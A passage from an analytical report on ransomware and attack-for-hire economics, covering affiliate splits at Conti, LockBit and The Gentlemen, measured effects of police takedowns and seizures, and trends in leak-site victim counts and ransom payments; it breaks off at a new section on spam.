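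Cornell and colleagues also found that the contacts fell into four phases. They compared who wrote to whom in different fortnights and found an average correlation of 0.43 within a phase and 0.09 between phases. One major change followed a coordinated move to another chat platform, so a change in the network doesn't necessarily mean the organisation changed. A single chart of all twenty months would mix these phases together.

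### LockBit's affiliates before and after Operation Cronos

LockBit relied much more heavily on affiliates. In February 2024 an international task force targeted it in Operation Cronos. *Operation Cronos*, the British National Crime Agency's own account, describes how officers infiltrated the group's systems, copied its data and source code, took over the panel and leak site, and locked the group out. They then used the leak site for a week to publish articles about LockBit. The Global Initiative, which studies organised crime, reports that the task force took down 34 servers and 14,000 accounts, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and arrested three affiliates in Poland and Ukraine.

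The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (May 2024) counts 194 affiliates up to the seizure. Of these, 148 had built attacks and 119 had negotiated with victims. As many as 114 had paid to join but apparently never received a ransom, which leaves about 80, or roughly four in ten, who did.

The agency counted 69 active affiliates in the months after the seizure, 64% fewer than the earlier figure of 194. The two figures may not be comparable, because the 194 appear to include everyone whom investigators identified up to February 2024. If some of them had already left, the seizure drove away fewer people than the difference between the figures.

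Police also chose which figures to publish, and they wanted affiliates to think that LockBit was a bad deal. LockBit's records might not show payments that affiliates arranged privately with victims. LockBit's own statements were no more reliable. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit's administrator apologised and said he had expelled the affiliate responsible. The seized records showed that the affiliate stayed, built 127 attacks and received several ransoms.

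In May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia named and sanctioned the administrator, a Russian, but did not arrest him. This fits the earlier argument that a safe country protects an operator better than it protects his affiliates.

A database leaked from LockBit's rebuilt panel in May 2025 listed 75 users. LockBit had labelled 62 of them "newbie" and only five "verified". Castaño and colleagues matched at least seven user names to affiliates from before Operation Cronos. Others may have returned under new names, but the labels suggest LockBit was now relying largely on beginners.

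The negotiations in the database also show how affiliates change programmes. A victim of the rival group RansomHub was puzzled to find himself negotiating with LockBit. The affiliate explained that he had moved and brought the victim's data with him. The Record's *Ransomware gang takedowns causing explosion of new, smaller groups* describes a similar move by the BlackCat member who attacked Change Healthcare, an American health company. When BlackCat collapsed, he offered the stolen data through RansomHub, which expelled him about a year later. An affiliate whose account is closed by an operator may still hold the stolen data and can use it to demand money under another brand.

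### The Gentlemen and the $48,000 dispute

The founder of The Gentlemen, who uses the names zeta88 and hastalamuerte, began as an affiliate. His crew, ArmCorp, worked for Qilin, a large ransomware franchise. On 22 July 2025 he opened an arbitration case against Qilin on RAMP, a criminal forum, and demanded $48,000.

By his account, as reported by the security firm Group-IB, Qilin's support staff told him that a firm acting for one of his victims had offered $60,000. He and the staff agreed that $200,000 would be acceptable, and then the chat with the firm disappeared. The $48,000 was his 80% share of the $60,000 offer. He feared that Qilin was negotiating with victims without its affiliates' knowledge, but his complaint does not prove that a ransom was paid.

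He was probably leaving anyway. Five days before he complained, someone uploaded a copy of The Gentlemen's ransomware to a public malware database. The copy already contained the address of the group's leak site. He also told the forum that he took 20 days to complain because he was busy writing his own ransomware. Group-IB suspects that he used the dispute to damage Qilin's reputation before promoting a competing programme. According to Sophos' *GOLD SHERWOOD*, he advertised the programme in September 2025 and offered affiliates 90% of each ransom.

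Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) finds nine active accounts in the leaked chats, organised around zeta88. He builds the software, runs the servers, assigns targets and manages payouts. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) counts 3,366 messages in 22 chat rooms; zeta88 wrote 1,891 of the messages and was present in 18 of the rooms.

Check Point Research also examined copies of the ransomware from 29 campaigns. Each copy contained the affiliate's identifier for Tox, an encrypted messaging service. There were eight identifiers in all, one of which appeared in ten campaigns. The administrator's own appeared in four, so he seems to carry out attacks as well as run the programme. The chats support this, as they show him encrypting at least one victim's systems himself.

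The counts of nine accounts and eight identifiers are close, but the whole group is probably larger. Group-IB estimates that it has about 20 members. The 29 campaigns equal only about 7% of the 412 victims on the leak site when Check Point Research counted, and the leak omits the channels for choosing targets and sharing tools. Cornell and colleagues found that the busiest members in Conti's chats appear early in any sample, while minor ones keep appearing later. A partial leak is therefore likely to include a group's most active members and miss some of the minor ones.

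Nobody has identified the leaker, who first asked $10,000 for the data and then gave some of it away. The files carry no signatures that would reveal selective editing. The Gentlemen confirmed that part of its chat server had been compromised and blamed its hosting company, 4VPS. It insisted that its control panel and leak site were safe, but it had an obvious reason to reassure its affiliates.

Analysts also disagree about what the chats mean. Most treat zeta88 and hastalamuerte as one person, but KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) describes hastalamuerte as a separate supplier of access to victims' networks.

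Ransom-ISAC goes further and argues that The Gentlemen is probably a successor to Black Basta, whose members Europol expected to return under a new name. Part of its evidence is that members of The Gentlemen had screenshots of Black Basta's chats, in which the nickname Tinker appears, as it does in the Conti leak. But Black Basta's chats had leaked in February 2025, and KELA notes that The Gentlemen's members studied them, so they could have taken the screenshots from the public leak. The screenshots alone therefore don't establish that the same people were involved, though Ransom-ISAC has other evidence, including a message about working on a rival's targets.

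### Dividing a $190,000 ransom

Check Point Research reports, based on blurry screenshots, that The Gentlemen obtained about $190,000 from one victim after first demanding $250,000. Ransom-ISAC describes a negotiation that ended with the group demanding $190,000 and the victim offering $15,000. If this is the same case, the victim may never have paid, but the sum still works as an example.

Affiliates who collaborate on an attack share their part of the ransom. The table assumes that three of them split it equally.

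| Operator's cut | Operator receives | Affiliates receive together | Each of three affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (most common under Ryuk) | $66,500 | $123,500 | $41,167 |
| 20% (Conti's most common cut, and LockBit's) | $38,000 | $152,000 | $50,667 |
| 10% (The Gentlemen) | $19,000 | $171,000 | $57,000 |

Moving from an 80/20 split to a 90/10 split gives each affiliate 12.5% more but halves the operator's income. The operator would have to attract twice as much in ransoms to earn the same amount.

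An operator who joins the attack loses less by giving affiliates 90% instead of 80%. If zeta88 were one of the three attackers, he would receive $19,000 as operator and $57,000 as an affiliate, or $76,000 in total. At 80/20 he would have received $88,667, so the 90/10 split costs him $12,667, rather than the $19,000 it would cost him if he stayed out of the attack. Unlike the boss in Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, he takes part in the crimes, perhaps because he feels safe where he lives, or because 10% alone doesn't pay enough.

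### Have affiliates gained bargaining power?

A fall in the operator's cut from 35% to 10% suggests that affiliates can now demand more. They also compare programmes. In the leaked chats, zeta88 and a colleague discuss which of seven might suit a supplier, considering each one's percentage and whether it pays reliably. zeta88 recommends only DragonForce and his own. John Fokker of the security firm Trellix told The Record that affiliates had become harder to control as REvil and Conti grew, and that many felt underpaid and went to work for themselves.

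However, the percentages are weak evidence of a general shift. Ryuk's 35% was the most common cut, but it appeared in only six of the 17 splits that Gray and colleagues found, and the others ranged from 10% to 50%. LockBit was still taking about 20% in 2025, when it was short of experienced affiliates. If affiliates everywhere had gained bargaining power, LockBit should have had to offer them more. The Gentlemen was also a new brand that needed to attract affiliates. Krebs (2026), in *Who Runs the Ransomware Group ‘The Gentlemen?’*, quotes Check Point's view that the group's 90/10 split was drawing experienced operators from competing programmes. A new business may offer such a discount temporarily and raise its price later.

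Control over the negotiation and the wallet may be a better sign of bargaining power. When zeta88, the founder of The Gentlemen, was at Qilin, he could not find out what had happened to an offer from his own victim. KELA reports that in his own programme, affiliates negotiate through their own accounts and hold the wallets, and he receives 10%. Affiliates therefore don't have to rely on him to pass on their share, though he has to trust them to report the ransom. But Check Point Research found zeta88 managing negotiations and sending out payouts, so his inner circle may work differently from the programme he advertises.

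At least one affiliate took advantage of this freedom. *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK found two exposed servers belonging to an affiliate called Azazel. He had set up his own leak site, Leakned, and kept the proceeds from extorting more than two dozen victims outside The Gentlemen's programme, even though the programme took only a 10% cut. Experienced affiliates have choices, but the records don't show that affiliates as a whole have gained power over operators.

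### What stays central

| Function | Conti | LockBit | The Gentlemen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Salaried developers | Operator, who lets affiliates make copies through his panel | Administrator, who lets affiliates make copies through his panel |
| Negotiation | The group has its own negotiators | Affiliates use the operator's chat system, and he sometimes steps in | Affiliates use their own accounts, though the administrator handles some cases |
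| Brand and leak site | Operators | Operator | Administrator |
| Payout | Conti and the affiliate split the ransom; employees receive salaries | About 20% goes to the operator's address | Affiliates hold the wallets and the administrator receives 10% |
| Hosting | The group's own chat server | Servers that the operator controls | Servers that the administrator runs, some of them rented from 4VPS |

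In all three groups, the operator keeps the software, the brand and most of the hosting, but control over negotiation and payout varies, which affects what a takedown can achieve. When police seized LockBit's panel, affiliates lost access to the tool they used to build attacks and to their chats with victims. A similar seizure at The Gentlemen would also stop affiliates from making new copies of the ransomware, but they could still negotiate with existing victims and collect ransoms from them.

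The Gentlemen is less decentralised in practice than its rules suggest, because so much of the work depends on zeta88. Arresting him, if police could reach him, might do more damage than the loss of a server, particularly as he told colleagues that he had built the control panel in three days with AI help.

### Did enforcement create the franchise?

Ransomware groups adopted affiliate programmes before the large takedowns, so the takedowns can't have caused the change. LockBit appeared in 2019, Ryuk was already sharing ransoms before March 2020, and spammers had used affiliates even earlier. The takedowns of Hive, BlackCat and LockBit came in 2023 and 2024.

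Growth and specialisation better explain why ransomware groups franchise. Ransomware costs roughly the same to write whether criminals use it ten times or a thousand, but every break-in takes skilled work. With affiliates, an operator can spread the cost of the software over many attacks without paying more wages. LockBit's affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024. Conti, by contrast, owed salaries every month whether or not its victims paid.

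Government pressure affected where franchises recruit. After a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in May 2021, President Biden threatened action against ransomware networks. Three large criminal forums then banned ransomware advertisements. The former leader of another ransomware group opened a forum called RAMP the same month, and by November Conti was advertising there. The founder of The Gentlemen also used RAMP to attack Qilin's reputation and later to recruit affiliates.

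Enforcement may also be making franchises more selective. Allan Liska of the security firm Recorded Future told The Record that running a large programme had become "incredibly dangerous" because of the risk of infiltration. He expected affiliates to join closed groups or start their own, which is easier now that ransomware code has leaked. The Gentlemen fits this only in part. Its founder left a large franchise and kept a small core around him but, judging by the records, his motives were money and ambition rather than fear of the police.

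The Gentlemen also kept growing after it was exposed. In July 2026, two months after the leak, *The Gentlemen Overtakes Qilin as Most Prolific Ransomware Threat* (Palmer, 2026) reported that it had become the most active group in a three-month count. In November it was threatening to leak data from the chipmaker Nvidia, though *Nvidia ransom demand* (Naprys, 2026) notes that it had offered no proof of a breach. Its affiliates seem to have put income ahead of the risk of exposure, while many of LockBit's apparently did not. One possible reason for the difference is that The Gentlemen's leak revealed mostly nicknames and chats, whereas Operation Cronos gave police the records of LockBit's affiliates and left the group without a working panel.

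## Measured effects of takedowns on ransomware and attack-for-hire websites

Attack-for-hire websites, known as booters, provide some of the best evidence on the effects of takedowns. Customers have to be able to find them on the web, and monitoring equipment detects many of the attacks they sell, so researchers can count visits and attacks before and after police act. Ransomware is harder to measure because most victim counts come from the criminals' own leak sites.

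### Two rounds of booter seizures

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines two rounds of domain seizures against booters, or attack-for-hire websites. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 large booters, about half of all those operating. American prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had also lost domains in December.

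Some of the researchers had helped the police by testing and ranking booters beforehand. This gave them unusually good data but meant they weren't independent of the operation. Their conclusions about it are unflattering, so there is little sign that their involvement biased them in its favour.

The seized domains sent visitors to a warning page hosted by the researchers, who logged 20.7 million requests by the end of July 2023. They used estimates from Similarweb, a web-analytics company, for visits before the seizures and for visits to other booters. These estimates correlated closely with the researchers' own logs.

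The researchers also had four counts of attacks. Many booters bounce traffic off badly configured servers, known as reflectors, which send the victim far more data than they receive. Two of the counts come from Hopscotch and AmpPot, research projects that run decoy reflectors and record the requests that arrive. The third comes from NETSCOUT, a network protection company that collects alerts from its customers. Its figures cover more kinds of attack but leave out minor alerts, so they miss some of the short attacks that booters sell. The fourth comes from the booters themselves. About three-quarters of them publish how many attacks they have carried out, and the researchers visited 207 booters every Monday to record these totals.

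### How far attacks fell

Attack numbers change with the season and over time, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Vu and colleagues fitted two years of weekly counts to a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary a lot. In simplified form it is

log(expected attacks in a week) = trend + season + β × takedown,

where "takedown" is 1 in the weeks when the seizures might have had an effect and 0 in all other weeks. The coefficient β measures how far attacks departed from the level that the trend and season would predict. For Hopscotch after the December seizures, β was −0.499. Since e^−0.499 is about 0.61, attacks were 39% below the expected level. The table converts the other coefficients in the same way. UDP is the internet protocol that reflected attacks generally use, and TCP is another protocol that attackers exploit in different ways.

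| Source | Weekly attacks before and after December 2022 | Model's estimate for December 2022 | Model's estimate for May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | +27% (not significant) |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | −33% (not significant) |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | +3% (not significant) |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks | 300,000 to 240,000 | −1% (not significant) | +3% (not significant) |
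| Booters' own figures | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | 0% (not significant) |

Vu and colleagues conclude that the December seizures cut attacks by 20–40% for at most about six weeks. A 20% cut lasting six weeks prevents 2.3% of a year's attacks (0.20 × 6/52), and a 40% cut prevents 4.6%. These figures may be too high, because the Hopscotch count later rose above its old level, so customers may have postponed some attacks rather than given them up.

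Part of the drop may also have been seasonal. At Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, Hopscotch recorded 37% fewer attacks than expected and NETSCOUT recorded 18% fewer UDP attacks, which are about as large as the drops a year later. The other two sources show no significant drop in 2021, while all four show one in 2022, so the seizures probably had some effect. But the model's data covered only two Christmases, and the researchers tried different durations for the effect before choosing one, which makes an effect easier to find. They describe their estimate as an upper bound.

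The May seizures had no statistically significant effect in any of the sources, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule one out. The 33% fall in the AmpPot data, for instance, has a 95% confidence interval from a 58% fall to a 9% rise.

### Sites came back faster than customers

Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 returned, after a median of 19 hours. All 11 seized in May returned, after a median of 42 hours. Nine of those 11 had already returned after an earlier seizure, and most operators who were ready to quit had done so in December, so the higher return rate in May doesn't show that the police had become less effective. Two of the 23 that stayed closed after December advertised their domains and source code for sale or looked for freelance programming work. The rest left without saying anything.

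The operators who stayed also learned to recover faster. After the December seizures, they took a median of eight hours from registering a new domain to getting the site working again. The nine sites that police seized twice took only one hour the second time.

Operators could replace a seized web address within hours, but months later they had not won back most of their customers. The returned sites together received 80–90% fewer visits than the seized sites had before December, even though 19 of the 25 had an address almost identical to the old one. Some of this drop came from booters that never returned, so the typical returning site lost less. Messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months. Some customers may have become afraid, and others may not have found the new addresses, since a major directory of booters had closed after the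 December seizures and search engines were showing fewer booters.

Attacks recovered within six weeks even though visits stayed low, which new booters partly explain. According to the booters' own figures, two large ones that accounted for over half of all attacks survived both rounds of takedowns, but they did not take over the closed booters' business after December. Small new booters did, and none of them became large. Some customers may also have switched to other kinds of attack, and resellers can order attacks without visiting a website.

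### Wholesalers and registrars

Many small booters own little equipment and resell attacks from larger ones, and their sites pass each order on automatically. Because the researchers received everything sent to the seized domains, they could see these orders arriving after the suppliers had closed. Ten suppliers received 97% of the order traffic, and four were also among the ten largest booters. In the week after the December seizures, the traffic fell from about 1,400 sessions a day to fewer than 300, so most buyers noticed quickly. One customer, probably a reseller, was still sending orders to a closed service months later.

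These figures cover only seized booters, so they may not hold for the rest of the wholesale trade. They do suggest that police can interrupt many small sites, including some they have never identified, by closing a large supplier. But the effect will be brief if the small sites can easily find another supplier.

The booters also began to move away from American registrars, the companies that sell domain names. American registrars had sold 43 of the 49 domains seized in December (88%), including 40 sold by Namecheap. They had sold 9 of the 13 seized in May (69%), including 7 sold by Namecheap. With so few domains, chance could account for some of the change, but operators have a good reason to move. The FBI can get a domain from an American company quickly, while in December it had to leave one booter to the local police because both its hosting and its domains were abroad. Repeated seizures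 may therefore make later ones harder by driving operators to foreign registrars.

### Police decoys and warning adverts

Before the December seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency set up several fake booters. When customers whose usual site had disappeared registered on one of them, they saw a warning that buying attacks is illegal. Police have secretly run criminal websites before to gather evidence, as the Dutch police did with the drug market Hansa, but the British agency mainly wanted customers to distrust every booter they found. It revealed the scheme in March 2023, and officers visited a few of the people who had registered.

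The decoys received 7,001 visits in about two months. Visits peaked at 1,234 on 30 December, roughly a third as many as the seized and returned domains put together, and interest faded within about a week. On Hack Forums, a large forum popular with inexperienced hackers, users warned one another about the traps. They also seemed more afraid of arrest than they had been five years earlier, when they mostly mocked the British police as incompetent. However, only a few posts expressed this fear, and the agency had prompted some of the discussion by posting there.

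An earlier British campaign has better evidence behind it. From December 2017 to June 2018 the agency bought Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that using one was a crime. According to Vu and colleagues' summary of a 2019 evaluation by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, and the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

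The other countries serve as a comparison group, which the studies of seizures lack. The comparison is imperfect because the agency aimed the adverts at buyers in Britain, while the researchers counted victims there. It relies on British customers mostly attacking British targets, which is plausible because so many of them are teenagers trying to knock an opponent out of an online game. Later adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results, so the British success may have depended on the time or place.

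Adverts may work on these customers because they are not very committed criminals. Fewer than 3% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, a network designed for anonymity. Many users wrongly believe that booters are legal, so a warning corrects that belief as well as adding a threat. Ransomware affiliates know that what they do is illegal, so there is little reason to expect a similar advert to deter them.

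### The 2018 takedown and a disagreement about what to count

In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter domains. Collier and colleagues found that attacks fell significantly for a few weeks, in both the decoy reflector data and the booters' own figures. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the same seizures in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, using traffic records from two internet providers and a large internet exchange, where networks connect to one another.

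Researchers bought attacks from four booters (attack-for-hire websites) and aimed them at their own equipment to learn what booter traffic looks like. The cheaper plans produced an average of 1.4 gigabits per second. A premium plan that cost $178.84 reached about 20 gigabits per second, roughly a quarter of the advertised rate.

Kopp and colleagues compared traffic over 30-day and 40-day periods before and after the seizures. Requests to one type of reflector fell to 23% of their earlier level at the exchange, and requests to another type fell to 40% at one of the internet providers. But they found no significant drop in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of systems under attack. One of the four booters they had tested was operating from a new domain within three days, and customers could still log in with their old accounts.

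Kopp and colleagues' study agrees only in part with Collier's, although Vu and colleagues cite it as agreeing. Both studies found a drop in requests sent to reflectors, which Collier's measured using decoy reflectors, but they differ over whether victims benefited. Kopp and colleagues counted victims only if they received more than one gigabit of traffic per second from more than ten reflectors, so they would have missed many small attacks. They also did not adjust for seasonal changes. However, some requests to reflectors come from people scanning for servers to misuse, so a drop in requests could exaggerate the drop in attacks.

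The 2022 figures show a similar gap. The decoy reflectors recorded drops of about 40%, but NETSCOUT, whose alerts come from attacked networks, recorded a drop of 16% for UDP attacks and almost none for TCP attacks. Victims therefore probably gained less than the decoy figures suggest. Kopp and colleagues argue that police should also get reflectors repaired or blocked, because other attackers can use them after a booter closes.

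After the 2018 takedown, surviving booters (attack-for-hire websites) took over much of the closed ones' business, and the market became more concentrated. After the December 2022 takedown, the business went to many small newcomers. The police seized more booters in 2022 and also used decoys. Either change might explain the different outcomes, but it is hard to tell from only two cases.

### Seven quarters of ransomware victims

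Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, counts the victims that ransomware groups name on their leak sites. The figures below come mainly from three of its reports: *The State of Ransomware* (2025), on the third quarter of 2025; *The State of Ransomware* (2026), on the first quarter of 2026; and *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026). The figures for the latest quarter come from *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026). The last column is the number of victims multiplied by the share that the top ten groups did not claim.

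| Quarter | Active groups | Top-ten share | Victims listed | Victims outside the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 51 | 68% | 977 | about 310 |
| Q1 2025 | – | 71% | 2,285 | about 660 |
| Q2 2025 | – | 63% | 1,607 | about 590 |
| Q3 2025 | 85 | 56% | 1,592 | about 700 |
| Q1 2026 | 71 | 71% | 2,122 | about 610 |
| Q2 2026 | 91 | 58% | 2,139 | about 910 |
| Q3 2026 | 117 | 49% | 2,830 | about 1,440 |

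Check Point Research sometimes revises its figures. It later gave the top-ten share for Q3 2025 as 57%, and its initial count for Q2 2026 was 93 groups. These revisions are much too small to affect the pattern.

### Has ransomware fragmented?

Check Point Research's report on early 2026 describes "two years of steady fragmentation" followed by a reversal. The number of groups rose from 51 in early 2024 to 85 in the third quarter of 2025. But the top ten groups' share was higher in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, so its fall to 56% took place within six months.

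Most of that fall may reflect the end of a campaign by one group, Cl0p, rather than affiliates spreading out. Cl0p finds a flaw in a widely used program, attacks many of the program's users at once and then posts their names together. One such campaign added about 390 victims in Q1 2025. Without Cl0p, the other nine groups in the top ten would have had about 1,230 of 1,894 victims, or 65%, and adding the next-largest group to complete the top ten would have raised this slightly. The top ten's share in the following quarter was 63%.

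Small ransomware groups did not grow much as large ones shrank or closed. Between Q1 and Q3 2025, the number of victims outside the top ten groups rose only from about 660 to 700, while the top ten's total fell from about 1,620 to 890. RansomHub, a major franchise, shut in April. Of the 85 groups active in Q3 2025, 47 listed fewer than ten victims.

The concentration of victims among the top ten ransomware groups in early 2026 is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on Cl0p. Even without Cl0p's roughly 127 victims that quarter, the other nine groups would have had at least 69% of the remaining victims. Four groups, Qilin, Akira, The Gentlemen and LockBit, had 41% of all victims.

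The ransomware market then fragmented more clearly than at any other point in the series. Between Q1 and Q3 2026, the number of groups rose from 71 to 117 and the top-ten share fell by 22 percentage points. Groups outside the top ten more than doubled their combined victims. They averaged about 13 victims each in Q3, up from ten, so the increase did not come only from very small groups with one victim each. Qilin, one of the leading groups, still listed more victims in Q3 (366) than in Q1 (338), although its share of the total fell from 16% to 13%.

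Even this may not last. In Q3, 42 of the 117 brands appeared for the first time, and new brands often disappear. Orova, for example, listed 35 victims in August and two in September (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). Another new brand, DeadLock, posted most of its victims in one batch in July, and many seem to have been old cases. Over the whole period, the market has swung between concentration and fragmentation, and the low point in Q3 2026 covers only one quarter.

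Check Point Research argued in 2025 that takedowns fragment the ransomware market, because affiliates of a closed group set up their own leak sites. In 2026 it argued that takedowns concentrate the market, because surviving groups absorb the scattered affiliates. One effect could follow the other. After RansomHub closed, for example, Qilin recruited many of its affiliates and went from 36 victims a month to 75. But unless Check Point specifies how long each stage lasts, almost any change in the top-ten share will seem to support its theory.

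LockBit's decline is the best evidence that police can do lasting harm to a single ransomware brand. Before Operation Cronos, LockBit accounted for 20–30% of all listed victims. It recovered to fourth place in Q1 2026, with 163 victims, but listed fewer in each of the next two quarters and dropped out of the top ten. Researchers quoted by Pogorelec suggest that affiliates who had moved to competitors had no reason to return. But ransomware groups as a whole listed almost three times as many victims in Q3 2026 as in Q1 2024.

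### What happened to the money

Ransom income followed a different trend from victim counts. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransoms for 2025. The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025* describes this as an 8% fall from 2024, but that compares an early estimate for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million and raised it to $892 million after identifying more payments. It expects the 2025 total to reach $900 million in the same way. Comparing the two early estimates gives a rise of about 1%, as does comparing the revised 2024 total with the expected 2025 total.

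Income was therefore flat while claimed attacks rose 50%, so groups earned about a third less per claimed attack. The main reason seems to be that fewer victims paid. Chainalysis puts the payment rate for 2025 at 28%. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, found a rate of 23% in the third quarter of that year, and 19% when the criminals had only stolen data, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. Check Point Research puts the rate at about 23% for the second quarter of 2026, down from 85% in 2019.

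Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) suggests that payment is more common. In its survey of 2,158 people whose organisations had suffered an attack, 48% of those with encrypted data had paid, close to the average of the past four years. The results needn't conflict, because Sophos' figure covers only victims who lost access to their data, and they have more reason to pay than victims of theft alone. But the gap is a reason not to treat 23% as the rate for all ransomware.

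Ransom payment sizes vary too erratically to be a good measure of enforcement's effects. Coveware's average payment was roughly $377,000 in Q3 2025, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. By Q2 2026 the average had reached $1.88 million, while the median had halved to $150,000. Coveware's *adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the high average to a few very large payments, particularly from law firms whose confidential files the Silent Ransom group had stolen. The average and median moved in opposite directions again the next quarter, when, according to Davison, the average fell to just over $1 million and the median rose to $400,000.

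Lower payment rates have many possible causes, including better backups and legal advice, and takedowns could contribute indirectly. A large franchise wants victims to believe that they will get their data back, since its other victims will hear if they don't. A group that expects to change its name in three months cares less. An error in the software of one small group, Obscura, makes victims' files unrecoverable if they are larger than one gigabyte. Check Point Research argues that if takedowns replace large brands with groups like this, more victims may decide that paying is pointless. The data don't yet confirm this, because payment rates were already low when the market was concentrated in early 2026.

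Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) also suggests why fewer payments may not discourage every group. Akira attacks many medium-sized companies, asks for relatively little and gets paid more often than average. A group like that can stay in business at a payment rate too low to sustain one that spends heavily on attacking carefully chosen targets.

### Fewer American victims, or just a smaller share?

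LockBit may have shifted its attacks away from American companies for fear of the FBI. The United States used to account for more than half of its victims, but only 21% in Q1 2026, while the shares from Italy, Brazil and Turkey rose. Check Point Research thinks LockBit is probably trying to avoid countries that pursue it, but adds that new affiliates with different targets could also explain the change.

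The Gentlemen's figures show why that caution is sensible. Only 13% of its victims in the same quarter were American. That looks like the group was avoiding American targets, but it may have attacked wherever it already had access. It had a stock of about 14,700 hacked FortiGate devices, which companies use to protect their networks, and many of these were in Thailand, Brazil and India. By contrast, 85% of Play's victims were in the United States.

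For all groups together, the American share of victims fell from 49.6% in Q1 2026 to 42% in Q3. The number of American victims still rose, from about 1,050 to about 1,190, because total victims rose so much. The lower share is therefore no sign that police had made American companies safer.

### The seizure of RAMP

On 28 January 2026 the FBI seized RAMP, the forum where Conti and The Gentlemen had recruited and where LockBit had announced its comeback. Other large Russian-language forums still banned recruitment by ransomware groups, so RAMP looked like a good target for enforcement.

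*The Post-RAMP Era* (2026), by Rapid7, a security company that monitors these forums, describes what followed. RAMP's administrator said he would not rebuild it. Screenshots then circulated that appeared to show members' email addresses and private messages, and several former members said parts looked genuine. Some users accused the administrator of working with the police, or suspected that RAMP had been a trap all along. He denied any breach, and nobody has proved either accusation.

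When RAMP closed, users moved to two other forums. T1erOne, a closed forum that opened in early February, admitted people who could prove they were active on other criminal forums or who paid $450. Qilin soon advertised there. Rehub, an open forum that had existed since August 2025, asked for little more than a username and password. LockBit and The Gentlemen had had accounts there since September 2025, and DragonForce joined on the day RAMP closed. Rapid7 concludes that recruitment has become more scattered and harder to monitor.

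Some criminals clearly valued easy access to recruits over the lower risk of exposure on T1erOne. The groups with accounts on Rehub had also spent almost nothing on a backup, which made RAMP easy to replace.

The seizure had no obvious effect on the number of attacks. Ransomware groups listed 732 victims in January, 684 in February and 706 in March, which is 23.6, 24.4 and 22.8 a day. Leak sites often name victims weeks after an attack, so the February figure would miss some of any immediate effect, but there was no large drop in March either.

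The top-ten share fell sharply over the next two quarters. Large franchises may have found it harder to recruit without RAMP as a central forum, which would help small groups. But the timing is the only evidence for this, and other events in the same period, such as the leak of The Gentlemen's chats in May, may also have contributed. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) suggests, as a possible explanation for the record, that AI tools have let criminals carry out more attacks. If these tools also made the business easier to enter, the number of small groups would have grown even without the loss of RAMP.

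### Why leak sites can't isolate the effect of police action

Trackers largely agree about how many names appear on leak sites. For August 2026, Check Point counted 1,042 victims and the security firm NCC counted 1,073 (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026*). For Q3, Comparitech, a technology research company, counted 2,627 against Check Point's 2,830, and it also found a record. The greater problem is that a listing doesn't prove an attack took place. Only 247 of Comparitech's 2,627 victims have confirmed one. Many of the others were probably attacked and kept quiet, but a group can also invent victims or post old ones.

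One break-in can also lead to the extortion of several victims. Coker describes how MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid The Gentlemen to delete its stolen data. The group later began listing MIP's clients to extort them as well.

Changes in the payment rate distort the count still more. If groups list every victim who refuses to pay and nobody who pays, a fall in the payment rate from 85% to 23% raises the number listed from 15 to 77 per 100 victims. Listings would therefore rise fivefold without any increase in attacks, so leak sites are a poor guide to the growth of ransomware since 2019. However, changes in payment alone can't account for the latest record. Listings grew by 32%, but if 77% of victims were already on leak sites in Q2 2026, they could have grown by only 30% even if everyone had then stopped paying.

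Even a perfect count of attacks would not show what caused a change, because quarterly totals combine the effects of police action, attacks between groups and other events. Devman's listings fell by 70% in Q1 2026, when Interpol put its operator on a wanted list and its leak sites went offline. SafePay's listings fell by 77% in the same quarter for unknown reasons. In September 2026, the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into Cl0p's leak site while police in several countries were arresting suspected members of ShinyHunters and KillSec.

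Vu and colleagues had two years of weekly booter attack counts, from sources that mostly did not depend on what criminals chose to publish, so they could compare attacks with an expected level. A similar study of ransomware would need reports from insurers, incident-response firms or victims, with the date of each attack. Comparing countries, as Collier and colleagues did for the British adverts, would be harder because ransomware groups can choose victims anywhere. If police pressure in the United States pushes groups towards Brazil, attacks on Brazil rise, and comparing the two countries would overstate how much the pressure reduced attacks in the United States.

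## Spam: what infiltration, leaked ledgers and test purchases found

Spam is easier to study than ransomware because spammers want strangers to find them and buy something. Researchers could follow the adverts, order the goods and see which bank took the money. They also infiltrated a network that sent spam, and obtained the hacked ledgers of two businesses that paid for spam.

### How an advert for pills earned money

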